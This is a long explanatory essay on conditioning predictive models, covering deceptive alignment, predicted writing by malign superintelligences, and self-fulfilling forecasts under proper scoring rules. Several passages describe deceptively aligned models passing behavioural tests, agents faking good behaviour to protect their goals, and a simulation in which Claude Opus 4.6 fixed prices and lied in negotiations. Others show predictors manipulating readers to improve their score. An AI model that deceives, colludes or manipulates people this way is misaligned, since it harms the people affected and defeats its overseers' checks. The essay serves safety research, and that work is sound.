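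Hubinger and colleagues reply that prediction is itself a simple goal. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting the next token lies in modelling the world, which any serious candidate model has to do whatever its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit needed to specify a goal makes training half as likely to find it. If human preferences take 50 bits more to specify than paperclips, a deceptive model that wants paperclips starts with an advantage of about a quadrillion to one over a model that shares human preferences. If prediction takes only three bits more than paperclips, the deceptive model's advantage over a predictor is 8 to 1. The simplicity of prediction thus removes most of the disadvantage, and other considerations then have to determine which model training is more likely to find.

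The order in which a model learns things also matters. Early in training, a model may pick up rough aims that only partly match what its developers want. If it understands the training objective before training has corrected those aims, it could pursue the objective only as a means to its own aims. A simple objective leaves less time for this to happen, because training can correct the model's aims sooner.

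Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for caring about later outcomes, so a deceptive model would need to have developed long-term aims without that reward. It would need situational awareness too, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its place in the world. Hubinger and colleagues think this knowledge matters only a little for predicting text. When they posted this argument online, a reader, Jacob Pfau, objected that situational awareness should become more useful as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger agreed that it is relevant in pretraining, but thought it more relevant in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world.

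The paper's main doubt concerns the cameras. The goal of minimising the loss is incomplete without a rule for what counts as the model's data. That rule has to cover cases absent from training, such as two possible data streams, or a world in which nobody is left to collect text. Many rules fit the training data equally well, and the simplest may be the general inductor's, which leads to anthropic capture. A rule that admits only real, physical data collection takes more information to specify.

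A deceptive model could do without that description, since it can work out at any moment which predictions would bring it the most power. But it needs a description of what counts as success for its own goal, such as what counts as a paperclip. Hubinger and colleagues think the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends mostly on which of the two descriptions is simpler, and they don't know which is. They suggest that developers could make deception less likely by collecting training data as simply as possible. Pfau's comment implies that data collection was already becoming more complicated.

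It is also unclear why "whatever this software scraped" should be a much simpler goal than "whatever these people rated highly", since both refer to a particular and rather arbitrary process. So the simplicity argument seems weaker than the considerations about long-term aims and situational awareness, which don't depend on how many bits it takes to specify a goal.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger puts the chance that scaling up pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024, because much larger pretrained models still look like predictors. This is one expert's judgement, and the models' behaviour can't fully confirm it. The 2023 paper warned that a deceptively aligned model could pass any purely behavioural test.

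### How a harmless predictor can write a dangerous plan

Even if training produces a perfectly myopic predictor with no aims, the model can output a plan that would be disastrous to follow, because the most likely author of the requested text may be dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, someone who found the record of an exceptionally strong game would have assumed that it came from very good human players. By 2022, such a record would almost certainly have come from a computer. The better AI systems become at some kind of work, the more likely it is that an AI produced an excellent example of it.

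Suppose a user asks the model for a complete solution to the problem of AI safety, dated this year. The model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a malign superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with aims hostile to theirs) that would produce such a document. It gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to human researchers producing one. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, then, 100 contain the AI's document and 10 contain the researchers'. The other 99,890 contain no such document, so the request rules them out. That leaves 110 worlds, and the AI is the author in 100 of them:

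$$P(\text{AI author} \mid \text{document}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

The malign AI was very unlikely before the request, but a human solution was ten times less likely. This can happen even if the training text contains nothing by a superintelligence, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing.

A hostile AI might publish safety research to persuade people to trust a method that doesn't work, or to build something the AI could exploit. It could also choose text that would manipulate the users of any earlier model that predicted it. A model of ordinary ability would only produce a rough guess at such a text. But Hubinger and colleagues compare relying on that guess to asking a human expert to imitate a malign superintelligence as well as possible and then taking the expert's advice, which would be a terrible idea even if the expert weren't superhuman.

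The simulated author chooses what to write based on what readers will do with it, and the readers then carry out the author's plan. The predictor remains consequence-blind, since it doesn't select the document for its effect on readers.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that users shouldn't condition on anything less likely than the existence of a malign superintelligence, because such an AI could probably arrange for the world to match the prompt. That assumption is pessimistic, because the AI would have to know what people were going to ask for. If it would produce this document only one time in ten, its share in the example falls from 91% to 50%.

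Under this rule, the method fails when malign AI is likely, which is when people need it most. It is fairly safe when malign AI is unlikely, but then there is less need for it. The proposal can only reduce the total danger if users find ways to make the model predict human authors even when malign AI is a real possibility.

### Making a human author more likely

One way is to describe a world in which people are slow to build powerful AI. A disaster could have destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a nuclear war could have set civilisation back while leaving some safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events can be undesirable, as long as the model estimates that they are reasonably likely.

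This helps against an AI that someone might build later, but not against one that already exists and could fabricate reports of the war. Suppose the model assigns such a war a probability of 1 in 100, and assigns the survivors a 1 in 50 chance of solving the problem in the decades that follow. The human explanation then has a probability of 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the AI explanation, so the AI explanation still accounts for 83% of the combined probability.

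Developers could lower that floor by training a model only on older text and asking it only about the years up to the present. The floor would then depend on the probability that a superintelligence already existed when the text ends, which would be much lower for 2015 than for today. But the model would learn nothing from newer text.

Another remedy is to shorten the simulated period, which gives an AI less time to appear. Short periods make a complete human solution even less likely, so the user would have to split the problem into parts that people could plausibly finish in that time. If the model assigns a 1 in 10 chance to people producing each part, the AI's share is only about 1% per part.

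The user has to run the parts in parallel. Putting the first year's results into the prompt for a second simulated year would describe a world in which a year of research appeared overnight, which is harder to explain than the same research appearing over a year. In a comment on *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, an earlier essay on the same idea, the author was "pretty concerned" about this and saw no easy way to bring later research into an earlier world. Much research depends on earlier results, so having to run the parts in parallel rules out a lot of what people would want.

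The risk also accumulates when the model is run for many parts. If each part independently has a 1% chance of a malign author, the chance of at least one among 100 parts is 63%. The total is lower if the outcomes are correlated. If the model is certain whether a malign AI exists, and only its users are unsure, then either every part has a human author or none does, and extra runs add no risk. In the example, though, the model itself is unsure, so extra runs do add risk.

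Removing AI-written text from the training data is meant to change what the model learns about how its data are collected. If the model reads a great deal about AI systems but nothing written by one, it might learn that its data never include AI output, however common AI is in the world. Hubinger and colleagues see several problems with this. Any AI text that slipped through the filter would contradict the rule. Nobody knows how to make a model learn this rule rather than another that fits the same data. And even perfect filtering wouldn't be enough, because a malign AI could manipulate people into writing what it wanted.

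They also consider asking only for proofs that a computer can check, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. They doubt that this would help much, because few of the things people want from a powerful AI can be written as proofs.

### Asking for less

The most reliable remedy is to ask for something that people would be fairly likely to write. If the probability of the malign AI stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance that it is the author depends on the request as follows.

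| Chance that people would produce the document | Chance that the malign AI is the author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Hubinger and colleagues suggest working through a list of requests from easiest to hardest and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because harder requests would then only add risk. Even a modest request could be useful. A model that predicted the work of one good researcher over a long run of unusually good days, well rested and in a good mood, might get much more done than the real person.

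"Conditioning Predictive Models" acknowledges that the method is limited, at best, to what some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a request is beyond any conceivable human group, the model will almost certainly predict text written by an AI. The hope is that research within that limit would be enough to show people how to make the next, more capable systems safe by other means.

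Using a predictor may have advantages over having people write the documents, even if the documents must be ones that people could plausibly write. One reason is that the predicted researchers only need to find the solution, which real people can then use. The survivors of a nuclear war might have no computers to test their ideas on, but people in our world could test them. A user can also condition on good luck, such as better cooperation between companies, instead of waiting for it.

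The other answer concerns the risk that safety research comes too late. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argues that when a plan has to survive several independent dangers, shifting risk from the most likely danger to a less likely one can improve its chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the research comes too late and a 1% chance that a prediction manipulates its users. The chance of avoiding both is 49.5%. If bolder requests change the two risks to 40% and 11%, the chance rises to 53.4%, even though the risks still add up to 51%. This only works while the risk of manipulation is low, which according to the essay it was at the time of publication. On the figures in the table, bold requests quickly raise that risk too far for the shift to help.

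All of this requires discipline from everyone with access to the model. Someone who asks it about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they retire, could accidentally get it to predict a malign AI's writing. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the biggest difficulties with the approach, because a careless prompt takes almost no effort to try.

### Why short tasks can still serve long plans

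Restricting a model to short tasks, such as writing one page or fixing one bug, helps in some ways. People can check the results more easily, and a modest document is more likely to have a human author. But short tasks alone don't make the model safe, because limiting the length of the text doesn't limit how far ahead the simulated character plans.

In the earlier example of schemers and ordinary people, 43% of opening gifts came from schemers. If software stops the model after a single move, 43% of its gifts are still the first step of a scheme, because cutting a text short doesn't change the probabilities of anything before the cut. The request for a favour never appears, but the person who received the gift may be more willing to grant one.

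In the same way, one email can be a step in a fraud that takes months, and one line of code can leave an opening for someone to use next year. The malign author in the calculation above needs only a single document. Starting a new session for each task may not help either. If the same prompt makes the same character likely every time, and notes or files show how far the plan has got, the character can take the next step in each session.

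The network may also be able to plan much further ahead than its short tasks require. People plan years ahead, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a model that predicts people well to contain the machinery for long-range planning, even if it uses this machinery only to predict. Further training could then repurpose the machinery to serve a goal of the model's own. It is uncertain how much of this machinery exists today, since the experiments on rhymes and code mostly found plans a few words long, in fairly small models.

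Limiting the length of tasks during reward training is more useful, because such training can only reinforce behaviour that leads to reward before the task ends. This makes a model less likely to develop long-term aims, but it doesn't remove the far-sighted characters that the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

### The proposal in 2026

Most AI systems that now assist with research are agents trained with rewards. They use tools, work through many steps, and play the part of an AI assistant rather than a human researcher. Hubinger and colleagues advised against asking a predictor for text that an AI would write, because the AI it predicts may not be safe.

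They also foresaw why developers might do it anyway. If a customer asks a model that is predicting a human whether it is human, it will say yes. This is misleading, and European lawmakers were already proposing to restrict it. Such a model also divides up a problem as a person would, whereas an agent trained with reward can learn to divide it into steps that suit its own strengths. The second problem is more serious because it makes the predictor, which is the safer system, worse at the work.

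The remaining safety case depends on what reward training does to a predictor. The hopeful possibility, described earlier, is that it conditions the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Even if the hypothesis holds, developers would have to find out which condition the reward has selected. A reward for helpfulness could select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would score well.

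The hypothesis could fail in two ways. Training might keep the planning machinery the model used to simulate a helpful agent and discard the rest of the simulation as unnecessary. Or the condition might be so complicated that storing it takes more information than storing a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. Either way, the result would be an agent, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that none of their methods for choosing a safe condition would then apply.

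The evidence so far is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison of models before and after post-training in which fewer than 1% of the internal features were new. This fits the earlier results on persona vectors, although a small share of new features could still matter a lot. In the same article, they describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for profit, and it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A ruthless businessman from the training text would do the same. The behavior therefore doesn't show that the model has goals beyond those of a character, though the distinction may not matter much to someone who depends on the output.

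*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes how the malign-author problem could return through reward. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so less capable characters get more reward. As the predictor improves, a character based on its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave starts to get more reward. Rewarding performance that only a superintelligent character could deliver then has the same effect as an overambitious prompt. Some of these characters would be misaligned, and much better at hiding it than characters taken from films.

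The essay presents long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, as a greater concern. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from training on such tasks at 20–25%, the highest of three estimates. Gaining resources and influence helps an agent succeed at these tasks, so training rewards it, and enough of this training could produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. Such an agent would have a reason to fake good behaviour to protect those goals, and rewards based on results would then do nothing to correct them. The claim about faking is the most disputable part of this argument. It may hold for most conceivable agents with long-term goals, but training starts from characters learned from human text, not from agents picked at random, and many of those characters would accept correction. According to the essay, developers had done little training of this kind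 as of November 2025 but were clearly moving toward it.

The essay still favours using AI systems to do much of the safety research, but it no longer relies on their being pure predictors. It recommends inspecting models' internal activity, finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and arranging the work so that a misaligned model would struggle to sabotage it. It also concedes that making an automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the problems people want it to work on.

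## Predictions that bring about what they predict

A prediction can change what happens if people act on it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model trained on past share prices and news articles. Investors ask it what a stock will cost in a year and trade on the answer. If the model forecasts a fall, they sell, which lowers the price. The forecast comes true, but a forecast of a rise might also have come true.

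Predictions can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a collision alarm, whose warning turns out false if the driver brakes in time.

Let $p$ be the probability that a predictor announces for an event, and $f(p)$ the event's actual probability once people have reacted to the announcement. The prediction is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning that it is still correct after people react. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because readers can rely on such a forecast when they make decisions. A forecast can help cause an event without being a fixed point. If announcing a 90% chance of a strike raises the chance from 20% to 65%, the forecast has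 made the strike more likely, but 90% is still too high.

A value-myopic model, which cares only about its present prediction, has no reason to overstate the chance of a confession in the detective story to make later text easier to predict. But it could gain from influencing the investors, because their reaction changes the very price it is predicting. Only consequence-blindness, which means ignoring the effects of the prediction, would rule this out.

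### A bank that fails if people expect it to

Suppose depositors trust a well-known model so completely that whatever chance of failure it publicly predicts for a bank becomes the true chance, which makes every prediction a fixed point. If it predicts 10%, a few nervous people withdraw their money, and if it predicts 95%, nearly everyone does.

Suppose also that we score the model by squared error. If it announces $p$ and the bank fails, the error is $(1-p)^2$, and if the bank survives, the error is $p^2$. When the true probability is also $p$, the average error is

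$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The expected score is 0.09 for an announcement of 10%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.0475 for 95%. A predictor that picked the announcement with the best (lowest) expected score of the three would announce 95%, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

Checking the model's track record would not expose the problem. Of the banks given a 95% chance of failure, 95% would fail, so the forecasts would look excellent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", accepts that even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling predictions.

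The score favours certainty, whether the certain outcome is good or bad. Announcing 1% would have scored even better if it had been an option. Hubinger and colleagues worry that highly predictable worlds are often bad ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They add that if people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, the score would reward the model for finding futures that merely seem good to its readers. And people will sometimes bring about a bad outcome anyway, because each depositor who expects the bank to fail is better off withdrawing, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

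### A false forecast with a better score

In the bank example, the predictor at least tells the truth. That is not guaranteed. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ of a strike makes the true probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$$

The only fixed point is 0.4, because $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The expected squared error of announcing $p$ is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1 - f(p))p^2 = f(p)(1-2p) + p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p$$

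The error is smallest at $p = 0$. The best-scoring predictor therefore announces that a strike is impossible, when the true chance is 20%.

To see why, let $q$ be the true probability $f(p)$. The expected error is the sum of $q(1-q)$, which measures how uncertain the event is, and $(p-q)^2$, which measures how far the forecast is from $q$.

| Announced | True chance | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Total error |
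|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |

Moving the prediction from 40% to 0% adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 for uncertainty, because a strike with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

The second row also shows what a consequence-blind predictor, one that ignores its own influence, might do. Suppose staying silent has the same effect on the workers as announcing 0%. The predictor would announce 20%, the chance of a strike if it said nothing, and the announcement would raise the true chance to 30%. Its prediction would be wrong, but it would not have chosen 20% for its effect on the workers. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that consequence-blindness makes a model miscalibrated but probably easier to align.

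The gap between the best-scoring report and the truth depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. The honest answer is still 40% in every row below, but the rows differ in how much the true chance moves when the forecast rises by one percentage point.

| Effect of one extra point | Best-scoring report | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 38.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.25 points | 35% | 38.8% |
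| 0.4 points | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 points | 0% | 20% |

A forecaster whom few people listen to has little to gain by shading the truth. The distortion grows quickly once many people listen.

### Would another scoring rule help?

Squared error and the logarithmic loss used in pretraining are both proper scoring rules, which means that honest probabilities score best as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which explicitly assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

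Without it, the guarantee fails. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues then proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores better. In the strike example, logarithmic loss gives a less extreme result than squared error, because its penalty for a 0% forecast is infinite if a strike happens. But the best report is still about 18%, when the true chance is 29%.

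Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. Starting from a fixed point, the penalty for a small lie is the square of a small number. A lie in the right direction also makes the event less uncertain, which improves the expected score in proportion to the lie, so for a small enough lie the gain is larger than the penalty. With squared error, the gain disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point is exactly 50%.

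They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a scoring rule equivalent to squared error. The distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. They generated the reactions at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how large the errors would be in practice.

For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring report as close to the truth as desired, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. If there are several fixed points, the rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there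 are three or more possible outcomes, and a language model's next-token prediction has about 100,000.

Their own bank example combines the two problems. A newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the readers' reactions make the true probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, but the best-scoring report under squared error is 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6%. An AI that optimised its score would therefore make a run very likely and also overstate its probability.

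### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call this subject performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that does something by being said. The survey describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model on data and the model's use then changes the data. For example, applicants who learn how a bank predicts credit risk may rearrange their finances to look safer.

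Researchers in this area distinguish two goals, which are the same when forecasts don't affect outcomes. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that the stable model's use produces, so retraining it on those data doesn't change it. In the strike example, 0% is optimal and 40% is stable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in their setting the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

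Sometimes there is no fixed point. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die, but if it predicts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. The prediction with the best expected score is 70%, the highest at which they don't get extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction above 70%, which would save most of these patients.

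### Would a language model do this?

The calculations so far describe a predictor that chooses whichever announcement will score best. They don't show that training produces such a predictor, and pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts stored text, not on whether banks fail.

The problem returns when someone uses the model to predict text from the future. A user might ask for next year's front page, as in the proposal to obtain safety research from a predictor. If people act on the predicted page, they may change what the real newspaper prints.

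Hubinger and colleagues call the model's response to this "fundamentally a question of generalization". Because the pretraining text is fixed, models that would exploit their influence, merely allow for it, or ignore it can all have the same loss. How a model behaves when its predictions do have effects therefore depends on how it generalizes from training.

There are reasons to expect a language model to account for the influence of its own predictions. People often write about the effects of their forecasts, as a central bank does when it publishes an inflation forecast partly to change what people expect, and a model learns to predict that reasoning too. The model may also have learned that people consult language models, in which case its predictions about next year would be less accurate if they ignored the people reading its output.

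A model can allow for the effect of its prediction without exploiting it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might start with a rough guess about what predictors will say and follow the reactions for a few steps. In the strike example, a first guess of 80% would give 60%, then 50%, then 45%, approaching the honest 40%. The method is somewhat arbitrary, because the first guess determines the answer when there are several fixed points, but it doesn't choose an answer because that answer would score well. To arrive at 0%, a model would have to compare possible announcements by the error each would produce, which Hubinger and colleagues consider more dangerous.

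### A dispute about solar cells

The 2019 online essay *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes how a model might come to make self-fulfilling predictions without having any goal. A user asks the model to fill in the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___" and then trains it on journal articles about whichever material it names. Suppose the articles on pyrite are mostly baffling and those on hematite are clear. If the model chooses the most coherent continuation, including the articles to come, it may answer "hematite" because those articles would be easier to predict.

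A commenter pointed out that this would be a mistake for a next-token predictor. If an article on pyrite always follows the word "pyrite", then some baffling article is certain to follow, and that is no evidence against "pyrite". A model that samples each word in proportion to its probability has no reason to avoid it. The essay's author agreed that the inference was illogical but thought a system that relied on rough rules might make it anyway, since people make similar errors.

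The commenter also argued that gradient descent, the method of small adjustments used to train these networks, doesn't reward manipulation, because it treats the outcome as given. In the strike example, if the true probability is $q$, training moves the forecast $p$ in proportion to $p - q$, so it stops when $p = q$, at 40%. The full slope of the error has an extra term, $f'(p)(1-2p)$, where $f'(p)$ is how much the true probability changes per point of forecast. Only this term pulls the forecast down to 0%, and ordinary training leaves it out.

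Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion for several kinds of repeated training. Under suitable conditions, such training leads to an honest fixed point, and the starting point determines which one. In the newspaper example, suppose each new model learns the true frequency of bank runs that its predecessor's forecasts produced. If the first forecast is 50%, the tenth retrained model forecasts about 12%; if the first is 70%, the tenth forecasts about 88%. A modest difference in the first forecast therefore determines whether the town's bank is likely to stay sound or fail, although nobody chose either outcome.

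For ordinary pretraining, the commenter's argument seems stronger than the essay's. The commenter explains why training doesn't directly push a model to exploit its influence, though a model might still learn a general habit of searching for the best-scoring answer and apply it to predictions that affect their own outcomes. Hudson lists such a search as one of four routes to manipulative prediction, along with generalisation from historical data, training methods that don't use gradients, and selection among models.

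### Selection without intention

Suppose a company tries three bank forecasters, each in a different city. One always announces a 10% chance that a bank will fail, another 50%, and the third 95%, and depositors believe them. The company keeps the forecaster with the lowest error, the one who announces 95%, because nearly all the banks in that city fail. None of the three searched for a forecast that would bring about its own outcome, but the company's choice rewarded a forecast's effect on the outcome, which ordinary training leaves out.

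Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a small experiment. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next round. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent learned to forecast 0. The researchers then used population-based training, in which many models train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to forecast more than 0.5 instead. Each model still learned only from its present error, but the replacement step favoured models that had made their own task easier.

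In a simulated news service, the same method made a recommender more accurate at predicting clicks. It also changed readers' interests faster and by more, and pushed the readership toward a single type of user more quickly. This extra influence appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. If that pattern holds more widely, tests on weak models could miss the problem.

Real developers also save many versions of a model during training and release the one that does best on some measure. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) identifies a subtle form of feedback that arises if developers choose the version whose forecasts were most accurate after people had started using it.

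### Tests of consequence-blindness

Krueger and colleagues ran another test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the player half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the present reward should always defect, so frequent cooperation shows that training has somehow rewarded the learner for a move's effect on the next round.

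Simple learners without a selection step passed the test. Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed even when the researchers set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which made the current reward high. It credited that reward to its current move, although the previous move had produced it.

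A similar problem arises in deciding how a language model should predict itself. If a model treats its answer as evidence about what similar models have already done, it may favour an answer that is correlated with good results, even though the answer doesn't cause them. The experiment doesn't show that language models reason this way.

In late 2023, researchers discussed how to use the game to test language models for consequence-blindness. One option is to describe the game in a prompt, but the answer would be hard to interpret because a model that cooperates may just be predicting what a far-sighted person would do. The other option is to train the model further on the game, rewarding only the present move, and see whether it learns to cooperate. The researcher who proposed the test would regard cooperation in that case as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the training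 text probably includes a description of the test, so a capable model might recognise it. One suggestion was to run the game in an invented language to make imitation less likely. The proposal did not include any results.

More recent experiments are closer to the bank example because they reward language models for forecasts of real events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b, each with one of five proper scoring rules as the reward. Most of these versions forecast better than the original. Training on squared error gave the lowest squared error, and training on the logarithmic score gave the most reliable probabilities.

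All five rules reward honesty equally in theory, yet they produced forecasters with different strengths. The calculations in this section also call for caution, because a trained model may end up far from the best-scoring report. The experiment compared accuracy and didn't test for manipulation. This kind of training can reward influence if developers publish the forecasts before the event and then reward the model based on the outcome, because an announcement may earn a high score by changing that outcome. It can't reward influence if nobody acts on the forecasts before the event.

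### From one model to the next

A language model's output can also become training text for its successors. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes two ways a current model can pass on its behaviour without anyone intending it. Companies have models solve problems, keep the successful answers, and train later models on them. Other output ends up on the web, where developers collect it with the rest of their training text.

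Suppose a model generates an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Students repeat it, and it spreads to blogs and textbooks. The next model is trained on many copies of it and becomes more likely to produce it. As in the card game, the selection happens between training runs, when people copy some outputs and ignore others.

The same could happen with predictions about people. If someone asks a model what they will do next and often follows the answer, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. Later models learn this regularity and predict it more confidently. Over time, the predictions that work best as suggestions persist, even though no model has searched for them.

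*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the mathematics of performative prediction to language models that help to produce their own training data. Changing such a model changes which prompts and answers go into the next training set. A stable point is a model that further retraining would not change. Such a model can still be bad, just as the forecaster in the newspaper example can be stable while its predictions keep ruining banks.

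This feedback also gives a model examples of forecasts that changed what happened. Earlier models made those forecasts, but if the model recognises its predecessors as similar to itself, it could learn what tends to happen when a model like it makes a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues note that the data would still contain no case in which the model's own prediction should have influenced the world but didn't. Training on this data therefore gives the model no reason to ignore the influence of its own predictions.

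### How much influence do AI forecasts have?

The size of the problem depends on how strongly people react to a forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that forecasts affect outcomes whenever they concern people, and gives share prices as an example. Hudson adds that inflation forecasts change how people spend, crime forecasts change where police patrol, and forecasts of hospital deaths change who gets treatment.

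AI is already used in many of these areas, and developers now train language models specifically as forecasters. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that people consult a predictor because they want its answer to affect what they do. It would therefore be odd to want such forecasts to have no influence.

A forecast also has more influence when many people receive it. If a hundred investors are all told that a price will fall, they will all sell at once, whereas trades based on different forecasts would partly cancel out. Asking several AI systems may not add much variety, because leading models tend to make similar errors.

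So far, there is little sign that these shared errors have spread to the best human forecasters. Before ChatGPT, people's forecasts went wrong on much the same kinds of questions as language models' forecasts do, with a correlation of 0.87. After its release the correlation was −0.28, but it should have stayed high if people were copying the models. Skilled forecasters have practice in questioning a number, though, and depositors deciding whether to withdraw their savings may be easier to influence.

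## Ways to make a predictor ignore the effects of its predictions

A forecast that nobody reads can't start a bank run, but it isn't much use either. Some remedies avoid this problem by asking the predictor about a world that its forecast can't affect. Others change how the predictor chooses its answer, how people score that answer, or what the predictor learns to predict.

### A forecast that nobody reads

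A counterfactual oracle, an idea from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, uses a random draw to decide whether anyone will see its answer. The developers later score the answer against what happened, but only if nobody saw it. The oracle's score therefore never depends on how readers react.

Hubinger and colleagues adapt the idea to language models. The prompt describes people who have committed to choosing at random whether to look at a model's output, and adds that the result was to ignore it. The model predicts what happens in that scenario, but real users read the prediction.

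In the earlier strike example, the oracle would answer 20%, which stops being correct once the workers read it. The method is therefore less suited to questions about strikes or share prices than to questions whose answers don't depend on anyone reading the prediction, such as how well a new material conducts electricity.

It also assumes that the model treats the draw as random. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a prompt that stated only that they had ignored one might suggest that a hostile AI had taken over. A draw provides an innocent explanation, as long as the result isn't too unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI having rigged the draw to come up "ignore". If an honest draw comes up "ignore" one time in 100, the hostile AI accounts for about 1% of those results. If an honest draw does so one time in a million, the hostile AI accounts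 for 99%. A generator based on quantum physics would be hard to rig, but the model has only the prompt's claim that people used one.

More frequent "ignore" results reduce this suspicion and provide more scores to train on. But people who keep the commitment then have to throw away more forecasts, including warnings they might have needed.

A very unlikely draw could also change how the people in the predicted world behave, because they might take it as evidence that they are in a simulation. Their behavior would then be a poor guide to how real people behave.

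Other predictors cause a more serious problem. Suppose one company hides its bank forecast, but a rival uses its own model to infer that forecast and publishes it. Depositors react to the published version, so the hidden forecast still affects the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a model ignore every such loop. They conclude that users probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI, which is stricter than their research proposal's existing requirement of a world without malign AI.

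### Asking only about the past

A prediction made today can't affect anything that happened last year. If developers train a model on text up to the end of 2024 and finish it in 2026, users could ask it about 2025. Developers could also train the model on all available text and ask how events would have gone if, say, a war had broken out in 2020.

Both versions assume that the model knows the current date. A model that believed it was in 2025 might still account for how its answer would affect 2025. The counterfactual oracle doesn't need a belief about the date, since it only has to predict the world described in the prompt, whether or not it believes that world is real.

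Asking about a recent gap in the data is safer but limits what people can learn, because little research fits into a year or two. An invented past could run for decades without AI, so it would be much more useful for research. But if that past included a nuclear war in 2020, it would contradict the training data of a model trained on text up to 2022. The model might then treat a report of the war as fiction, or as a sign that a superintelligence had tampered with the records.

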